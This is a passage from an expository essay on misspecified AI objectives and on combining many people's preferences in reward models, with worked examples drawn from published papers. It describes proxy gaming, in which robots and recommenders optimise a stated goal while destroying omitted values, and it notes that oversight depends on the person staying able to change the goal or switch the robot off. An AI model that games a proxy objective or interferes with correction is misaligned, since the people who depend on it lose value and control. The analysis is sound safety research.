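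A sufficient condition is that an attribute's *sensitivity*, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as the utility of a little more of it divided by the resources that uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. They also require utility and resource use to be sums over attributes, and each extra unit to use at least some minimum amount of resources. A person with Ana's constant weights and a flat budget doesn't meet the condition. If homes and parks use the same resources, Ana wants only parks, and a robot whose goal includes only parks gives her that. Omitting features doesn't harm her as long as the goal keeps the one with the most value per unit of resources. Most people aren't like Ana, and incomplete goals are more dangerous for them.

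Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the algorithm's goal includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the algorithm ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, overall utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the goal includes.

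The assumption that lowering an attribute always frees resources is doubtful in some cases. If nobody wanted to buy homes in a town with no parks, a builder who cared only about selling homes would have a reason to keep some parks. The theorem also assumes that the robot can exploit every trade-off, which is more realistic for more capable robots. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes an experimental study in which Pan reported that more capable agents often score higher on the stated goal and lower on the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results among arguments for limiting how hard a system optimises.

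### Three remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that its goal omits. Starting from (1, 1, 1), a robot that maximises √a + √b with c fixed reaches (5.5, 5.5, 1), which raises the person's utility from 3 to about 5.7. Any gain on the stated goal now also raises the person's utility, but the robot has to know what it must not affect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the list is long and unknown.

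Another remedy is to let the person replace the goal at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may waste resources, since it could destroy a lot of c for a tiny gain in a. The person's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. But if the robot takes from omitted attributes only to increase the ones in its goal, the person can name the attributes with the highest sensitivities, let the robot work for a short time, and then choose again. Each round leaves the person better off as long as the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react, and the person can keep going until the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as the ones in the goal.

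Combining the two remedies reaches the best state. At each step, the goal includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the robot leaves the rest alone. From (9, 2, 1), the person would name c and a.

| Step | State | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (9, 2, 1) | 5.41 |
| Trade a for c | (5, 2, 5) | 5.89 |
| Trade a for b | (3.5, 3.5, 5) | 5.98 |
| Trade c for a | (4.25, 3.5, 4.25) | 5.99 |

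Further steps approach (4, 4, 4). The person never has to write down a complete goal, but they do need to know which attribute matters most to them at the moment, which amounts to knowing their trade-off rates near the current state. They must also remain able to change the goal without the robot interfering.

### Treating stated weights as evidence

A robot could also take its goal less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target, preferably by dirt paths and not over grass. She tests her weights on land with only grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about, and drives straight into it because her weights don't penalise lava.

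Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the stated weights as evidence about the intended ones. They assume that a designer tends to state weights that lead to good behaviour in the places where she expects the robot to work. Let w* be the weights she intends, and let φ̃ be the average features the robot would collect there if it followed the weights she states. The probability that she states those weights is then proportional to

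e raised to the power β × (w*·φ̃),

where a higher β means a more careful designer. From this and a prior belief about w*, the robot can use Bayes' rule to work out which intentions are likely.

There was no lava on the test ground, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer states. Her stated weights therefore don't change the robot's belief about the weight she intends for lava. This calculation treats a zero weight that someone has tested differently from one that nobody has thought about, even though the two look the same in a weight vector.

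Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it can take six steps on dirt, each worth −1, or three across lava, and it believes the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. For linear rewards, the expected score depends only on the average weights. The average for lava is 0, so the lava route scores 0 and the dirt route −6, and a robot that maximises expected reward takes the lava route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. If the robot judges each route by the worst plausible weights, the lava route scores −30 and the dirt route still scores −6, so the robot stays on the dirt.

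The same reasoning can stop a robot from exploiting errors in its features. Suppose two sensors identified the target correctly during testing, but in a new place one sensor classifies some squares as the target and the other classifies them as grass. The designer's weights rely on the sensor that is now wrong. Since either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in testing, the robot can't tell which one she meant to rely on, so it heads for a square that both sensors classify as the target.

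Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this approach in four versions of a small grid world. In two, the robot had a feature for each type of ground, including lava. In the other two, it had only raw measurements, with no feature built to detect lava. They report that their robot did much better than one that followed the stated weights literally. A later paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the stated reward linear but lets the intended reward take any form for which the robot can do the inference.

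The method assumes that the robot knows where the designer tested her weights and that she chose them well for those places. The robot also needs a measurement that differs between lava and familiar ground, since it can't be uncertain about the weight of something it doesn't detect. Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar that might be bad, so it would also take a longer route to avoid a harmless new footbridge.

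## Combining many people's weights in AI training

Developers usually train a language model on the preferences of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a *reward model* on people's comparisons of answers, so that it can score any answer to a prompt. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Each answer gets a single score for everyone, so training the reward model also settles how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

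### Fitting one reward to many comparisons

Suppose the reward is linear, so that an answer's score is the dot product of its features and one weight vector. Each time someone prefers one answer to another, the model incurs a loss of

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.13 when d is 2, 0.69 when d is 0 and 2.13 when d is −2. A computer adds up the losses over all comparisons and adjusts the weights until the total is as small as possible. This amounts to finding the weights under which the Bradley–Terry–Luce model makes people's actual choices most probable.

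If two thirds of people prefer one of two answers, the total loss for that pair is smallest when the preferred answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other, because the model then predicts that it wins two thirds of the time. That gap makes sense for one indecisive person, whose wavering shows that the answers are close. If everyone in a population is sure of their own view, the gap reflects only the size of the majority, not how much either side cares.

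Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this method suits people who are making noisy guesses at a shared truth, but that people with different values need a method judged by the standards of voting theory. In their framework, *linear social choice*, each person ranks the answers by their own weight vector. The rule for combining them takes only these rankings as input and must return a ranking that some single weight vector produces, so that the reward can also score answers nobody has ranked.

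They test rules against two main requirements:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward must rank it higher.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's preferences over every pair fit together into one ranking, and some weight vector produces that ranking, the rule must return it.

The second requirement does not apply when majority preferences form a cycle. The first seems hard to object to, and every standard voting method satisfies it when any ranking is allowed.

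### How the fit can overrule everyone

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward fails both requirements for a wide class of losses, including the one above. The main condition is that the loss is *convex*, meaning that each further step in the wrong direction increases the loss by at least as much as the last.

Their construction has six answers in three close pairs. Here is a version with two features, detail and friendliness, measured relative to answer R. Two thirds of people have weights of (1, 4), so they like both features but like friendliness much more. The other third have weights of (−1, 0), so they dislike detail and are indifferent to friendliness.

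| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| P′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Q′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| R′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 15 pairs, R and R′ are the only one on which everyone agrees. Everyone prefers R′, the majority because it is slightly friendlier and the minority because it is slightly less detailed. The weights that minimise the loss are about (0.42, 0.09). They rank the other 14 pairs as the majority does, but wrongly rank R above R′.

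The reason is easier to see if we ignore the small differences within each pair. People split two to one over P and Q, over Q and R, and over P and R, so the loss would be smallest if all three gaps were 0.69. They can't all be 0.69, because the gap between P and R is the sum of the other two. The best compromise is 0.47 for each of the two smaller gaps and 0.94 for the gap between P and R. P has one more unit of detail than Q, and Q has one more unit of both features than R, so these gaps give detail a weight of 0.47 and friendliness a weight of zero. R′ beats R only if friendliness has more than twice the weight of detail. The unanimous votes for R′ pull the weights in that direction, but R and R′ are so alike that even a large change in the weights barely reduces the loss on those votes.

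Nasipuri and colleagues report that one of the proof's weight vectors is wrong and that correcting it establishes the result. They don't say which vector, but it is probably the majority's. Ge and colleagues set that vector to (1, 1), which gives R′ a score of −0.05 here and so ranks it below R. Changing it to (1, 4) produces the intended ranking, and the same fix works in general if the second weight is large enough.

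The linear reward and the loss cause the failure only in combination. If the reward model could score each answer separately, the same loss would rank answers by their average position in people's rankings, as the *Borda count* does, and this method respects unanimity. Adding the people's own weight vectors also avoids the failure. Two parts of (1, 4) and one of (−1, 0) give (1, 8), which puts R′ above R. A sum with positive multipliers always respects unanimity, which is the easy half of Harsanyi's theorem.

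However, a sum can fail the majority requirement. If the minority's weights were (−5, 0), the total would be (−3, 8), which ranks Q above P although two thirds of the people prefer P. Someone who wants to maximise total utility would defend that result, since the minority cares more. I therefore find the failure of Pareto optimality much more damaging than the failure of majority consistency. Even so, the theorem shows only that Pareto failures exist, and in the example with R and R′, each person loses just 0.1 when R beats R′.

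### A rule based on pairwise wins

One fix is to penalise the reward only when it disagrees with a majority, regardless of the majority's size. Ge and colleagues show that this achieves majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can guarantee both.

The proof uses four features and nine answers. Eight answers have a 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and the ninth has 0.2 on every feature. The ninth wins every majority vote, but no weights can rank it first, because one of the other eight always scores higher. Whichever answer the rule ranks above the ninth, there is an electorate with the same majorities in which all five voters prefer the ninth to that answer. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same ranking for that electorate too.

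The rule that Ge and colleagues propose therefore also uses unanimous preferences. It builds on Copeland's method from voting theory.

1. For each answer, count how many others it beats by majority vote.
2. Consider only rankings that some weight vector produces and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Put first the answer with the highest count that can come first in such a ranking. Given that choice, fill second place the same way, and so on.

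In the example, P beats five answers, P′ four, Q three, Q′ two, R′ one and R none. Weights of (1, 4) produce that ranking, so the rule returns it. The rule satisfies both requirements. It also always puts an answer first if most people rank it first, and a winner never loses by moving up in somebody's ranking. But when two groups that get the same ranking separately vote together, the rule can give them a different one. In the example, it also gives the minority no influence except where everyone agrees.

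Unanimity is fragile in practice, since one careless click among a thousand annotators is enough to remove the protection for a pair. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing training methods.

### Measuring the departure from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that the fitted reward can still fail both requirements even after squares and products of the features are added, and that the same holds for polynomials of any fixed degree. However, Hollender and Kraiczy also found that if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, the fit satisfies Pareto optimality, although it can still fail majority consistency.

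Nasipuri and colleagues allow for the possibility that no linear reward meets the requirements. They look for the smallest total slack that makes the adjusted reward respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except the majority preferences they drop to break cycles. This calculation is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

The weights that need the least slack can still rank answers badly without it, and they have to rank new answers without it. Suppose four answers have values of −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and one person ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. A positive weight gets two of the six pairs wrong, and a negative weight gets four wrong. Yet total slack is smallest with a slightly negative weight, because a positive weight puts the answer at 60 far above the others, and correcting that takes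 a lot of slack. Nasipuri and colleagues' second program therefore adds a penalty for each comparison that the weights alone get wrong.

They tested both programs on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used rankings from 500 groups, with every statement represented by 768 features from a text-processing model. The table shows the share of preferences that the weights alone reversed.

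| Method | Unanimous | Majority but not unanimous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The paper reports a 16.12% reduction in violations, but 16.12 is the difference in percentage points between 17.51% and 1.39%. The relative reduction is about 92%. The first figure in the table also suggests that the usual loss overrules unanimous groups in real data, though only for about one in 45 unanimous preferences.

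But these are violations among the same preferences the programs used to choose the weights. Four statements form six pairs, so 500 groups give at most 3,000 comparisons, and 768 weights can easily fit chance patterns in them. For the same reason, the low total slack, about 0.002, is weak evidence that the preferences are linear. A better test would count violations in groups whose rankings weren't used to fit the weights.

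### What a few answers can reveal

Annotators often answer anonymously, so a developer may know only one comparison from each person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask how much a developer can learn about a large population from such answers. They assume that every person's weight vector has length 1 and that the developer can ask about a change in any direction.

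One comparison per person is enough to find the direction of the average weight vector. Suppose each question offers a change in a random direction, and we record that direction if the person prefers the change and the opposite direction if they don't. For a single person, the average of the recorded directions over many questions would point along that person's weight vector, because the components perpendicular to it are equally likely to point either way and so cancel out. Averaging over the population therefore gives the direction of the average weight vector, even if each person answers only once. With linear utilities, this direction is all one needs to find the answer with the highest average utility.

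The same symmetry explains Hollender and Kraiczy's exception. When comparisons cover every direction evenly, the weights that minimise the usual loss point in the same direction as the average weight vector, and an average can't reverse a preference everyone shares. Real comparisons are rarely so even. For example, the answers a language model produces for people to compare may vary a lot in length but little in honesty.

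One comparison per person can't always show what people disagree about. Suppose half the residents of one town have weights of (1, 0) on housing and parks, and the other half have (−1, 0). In a second town, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). If two options differ in both housing and parks, each town splits evenly between them, so a developer who asks each resident only one such question can't tell whether a town is divided over housing or over parks.

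Asking each resident about two changes, (2, 1) and (2, −1), distinguishes the towns. In the first town, each resident wants both changes or neither, while in the second, each wants exactly one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weight vectors, given enough people. A developer could then, for example, choose answers by average utility minus a penalty for how much utility varies between people. Developers can't recover the distribution this way from a data set without annotator identifiers, because they can't tell which two answers came from the same person.

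The argument here relies heavily on the assumption that all weight vectors have the same length. This is one of the ways of comparing utilities between people that we considered for Ana and Ben, and whether the vectors have the same length depends on the units of the features.

### Distortion

A voting rule can also lose utility because it uses only people's rankings, not their utilities. Suppose 51 people value answer X at 0.51 and answer Y at 0.49, while 49 people value X at 0 and Y at 1. X wins the vote with a total utility of about 26, but Y would have provided about 74, or 2.8 times as much. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the largest such ratio possible for any electorate.

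Without information about features, even the best rules have a distortion that grows with the number of options, and the number of possible answers to a prompt is practically unlimited. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that with linear utilities, distortion can have a bound that depends only on the number of features, k. The result assumes that weights and feature values are never negative, that each person's weights add up to 1, and that each answer's feature values do too. It also assumes that every person's weight vector is a blend of the answers' feature vectors.

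One rule selects, for each feature, the answer that has the most of it. Each person then votes for a favourite among these finalists. The proof of the rule's guarantee has four steps.

1. A person's weights add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/k.
2. The weight vector is a blend of the answers, so some answer has at least 1/k of that feature. The finalist for the feature has at least as much.
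3. That finalist is worth at least 1/k × 1/k to the person, so their favourite finalist is too.
4. There are at most k finalists, so the winner gets at least 1/k of the n votes. Its total utility is at least n/k³, and no answer can be worth more than n in total.

With k features, the distortion is at most k³, or 27 for three features. No rule that always picks a definite winner can guarantee a distortion below roughly k². The best lottery over answers lowers it to about √k, ignoring constant factors.

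These bounds are for the worst possible electorate, and real electorates may be far from it. Still, the bounds are reassuring only when there are few features. With the 768 features in Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment, k³ is about 450 million, and even √k is about 28.

### The impact of a system

Wojtowicz and colleagues study how a deployed system affects each person over all the choices it makes, whereas the discussion so far has been about which ranking to return.

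Suppose that in each choice the system picks the first of two options with probability p, and that the first option's features minus the second's are α. A person with weights w gains w·α if the system picks the first option. Compared with tossing a coin, the person's expected gain from the choice is (w·α)(p − ½). Averaging over all the choices the system faces gives the person's welfare,

E[(w·α)(p − ½)] = w·E[α(p − ½)].

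The weights factor out of the average, as they did for a robot's feature expectations. The vector E[α(p − ½)] is the system's *impact*, which lists how much more of each feature the system delivers on average than a coin flip would. The impact is the same for everyone, and each person's welfare is the dot product of the impact and their own weights.

Suppose an assistant makes small planning decisions for the town. Leaving tax aside, Ana's weights on housing and parks are (2, 3) and Ben's are (3, −1). In half the decisions, the first option minus the second is (4, −4), so the first has more housing and less park. In the other half, the difference is (4, 4). Always picking the first option in the first kind of decision contributes ½ × ½ × (4, −4) = (1, −1) to the impact, and always picking the second contributes (−1, 1). The second kind of decision contributes between (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

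The possible impacts therefore fill a square with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The set is *convex*, meaning that it contains every blend of its points, because a system can mix two ways of behaving. In general, the set is a many-sided shape with opposite sides parallel, and each person's favourite impact is still a corner unless there is a tie.

| System | Impact | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
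|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | (0, 2) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Ben's favourite | (2, 0) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Equal chance of either | (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Ben's favourite also has the highest total. But if the council maximises total welfare using the weights people report, Ana has a reason to lie. If she claims weights of (2, 9), the summed weights become (5, 8), the assistant moves to (0, 2), and her true welfare rises from 4 to 6.

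The last row is a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and does whatever that person wants. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked. If everyone has the same weights, the system does what they all want. A random dictatorship doesn't require an actual lottery. An assistant with weights of (1, 1) is indifferent in the first kind of decision, where Ana and Ben disagree, so it tosses a coin. In the second kind, it picks the first option 99.97 per cent of the time. Its impact is almost exactly (1, 1).

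Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the usual way of fitting a reward has a similar effect. If the system faces the same mix of choices after training as during training, its impact is the same as if it copied a randomly chosen annotator on each question. When annotators answer consistently and each supplies the same share of the answers to every question, this is a random dictatorship.

That is consistent with Ge and colleagues' theorem, because the match holds for the average impact over all choices, not for each choice. A random annotator would always choose R′ over R, while a system with the fitted reward does so only 49 per cent of the time, but the system's other choices offset the difference. Such mistakes don't affect welfare in this framework if their effects on each feature cancel out.

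A random dictatorship can also produce far less welfare than is possible. If one person cares intensely about something and everyone else is mildly opposed, the outcome is mostly what the others want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the share of possible welfare the rule achieves can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a weight vector to each participant in four sets of real choices to see how much welfare the rule loses in practice. The sets covered which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should get donated food, which of two chatbot responses was better, and, in a trolley problem, which of two groups of characters should survive an accident that is sure to kill one of them. The majority margin is the average difference between the shares of people choosing each option.

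| Choices | Features | Majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss rises as agreement falls. A margin of 0.66 means that the average kidney choice splits people 83 to 17, and 0.41 means about 70 to 30. People who decided about food mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, but they had a lower margin than people who judged chatbots, who disagreed even about that. People who agree on the sign of every weight can still disagree when options trade one feature against another.

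Some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot responses would be worse off than under a coin toss, whether the system maximised the total, used the fitted reward or followed the random dictatorship. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor on everyone's welfare and maximising the total subject to that floor. The solution is another weighted sum, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the chatbot data, average welfare fell as the floor rose, and most of this drop came from a small number of people whose inclusion lowered welfare for nearly everyone else.

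Adding people's weight vectors means comparing utilities between people. People who choose more consistently get longer fitted vectors, so if we add the vectors without rescaling them, these people count for more than less consistent choosers, who might care just as much.

### A weight vector for each user

When an answer affects only the person who asked for it, a developer can avoid combining people's weights. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto and colleagues train a reward model to learn features from many people's comparisons, then give each user a separate weight vector over those features. Because the features stay fixed, a new user has to supply only enough comparisons to fit the weights.

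One user might put a large positive weight on detail and another a negative weight, so the same model would rank the same answers differently for each. Barreto and colleagues report that the benefit of their method depends on how much the people in the training data disagree. The method either clearly outperforms the alternatives they tried, including a single reward for everyone, or matches them with a simpler design.

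Personal weights don't help with a decision that affects several people, such as who gets a kidney. They also can't express a concern that the shared features miss. If few people in the training data care about plain language for readers with dyslexia, the model may never learn a feature for it, and a user who needs it then can't give it any weight.

### Do people's choices fit the linear model?

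Most of these results are theorems about people whose utilities are linear in known features. Ge and colleagues' impossibility result depends on this assumption less than the others, because it shows that the usual fit can fail even when everyone's utility is linear. The positive results may not hold if utilities aren't linear in the chosen features. One comparison per person might not identify the best answer, the k³ bound might not hold, and a person's welfare might not be the dot product of their weights and the impact. The impact theorem also requires the features to stay fixed, but training a language model may change its internal features along with the weights.

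Wojtowicz and colleagues tested linearity on their four data sets. For each person, they fitted a linear model and a curved one with an extra squared term for every feature, then checked both on choices left out of the fitting. *Log loss* is the average of the loss defined earlier, so lower is better.

| Choices | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, curved | Log loss, linear | Log loss, curved |
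|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 0.285 | 0.263 |
| Food distribution | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.447 | 0.542 |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.005 | 2.024 |
| Chatbot responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 0.512 | 0.544 |

They conclude that the linear model is the better estimator in three of the four cases. That is fair for prediction from limited data, but it is poor evidence that people's utilities are linear. A curved model has twice as many numbers to fit, so it can perform worse with 50 comparisons even if it is closer to the truth. In the one data set with hundreds of comparisons per person, the curved model performed better overall and for 56 of the 77 people.

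In the kidney data, about a quarter of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already answered. People contradicted themselves on 6.9 per cent of these repeats, so no model could predict more than 93.1 per cent of them correctly. The linear model predicted 89.9 per cent and the curved model 92.5 per cent. Adding curvature therefore closed most of the gap between the linear model and the 93.1 per cent limit.

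The trolley result provides little evidence either way. A model that gave every choice a probability of one half would have a log loss of 0.69, and both models did worse because they made confident predictions that were wrong. The chatbot result is mixed, and its 15 features came from a learned, non-linear summary of the text.

The difference may not matter much when a designer chooses what a system should do. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total welfare a designer would lose by assuming linear utilities if the curved ones were correct. The loss was 1.1 per cent for kidneys, 0.9 per cent for food, 1.7 per cent for trolley problems and 4.0 per cent for chatbot responses. These small losses are consistent with Dawes's finding that rough weights often do nearly as well as the best ones.

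But the test covers only one kind of non-linearity. Squared terms can't represent someone who counts dependents only if they are young, as two people said they did when Keswani and colleagues interviewed them about kidneys. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted interactions between features only for the trolley problems, where they had to estimate 190 extra weights from each person's 69 or so comparisons.
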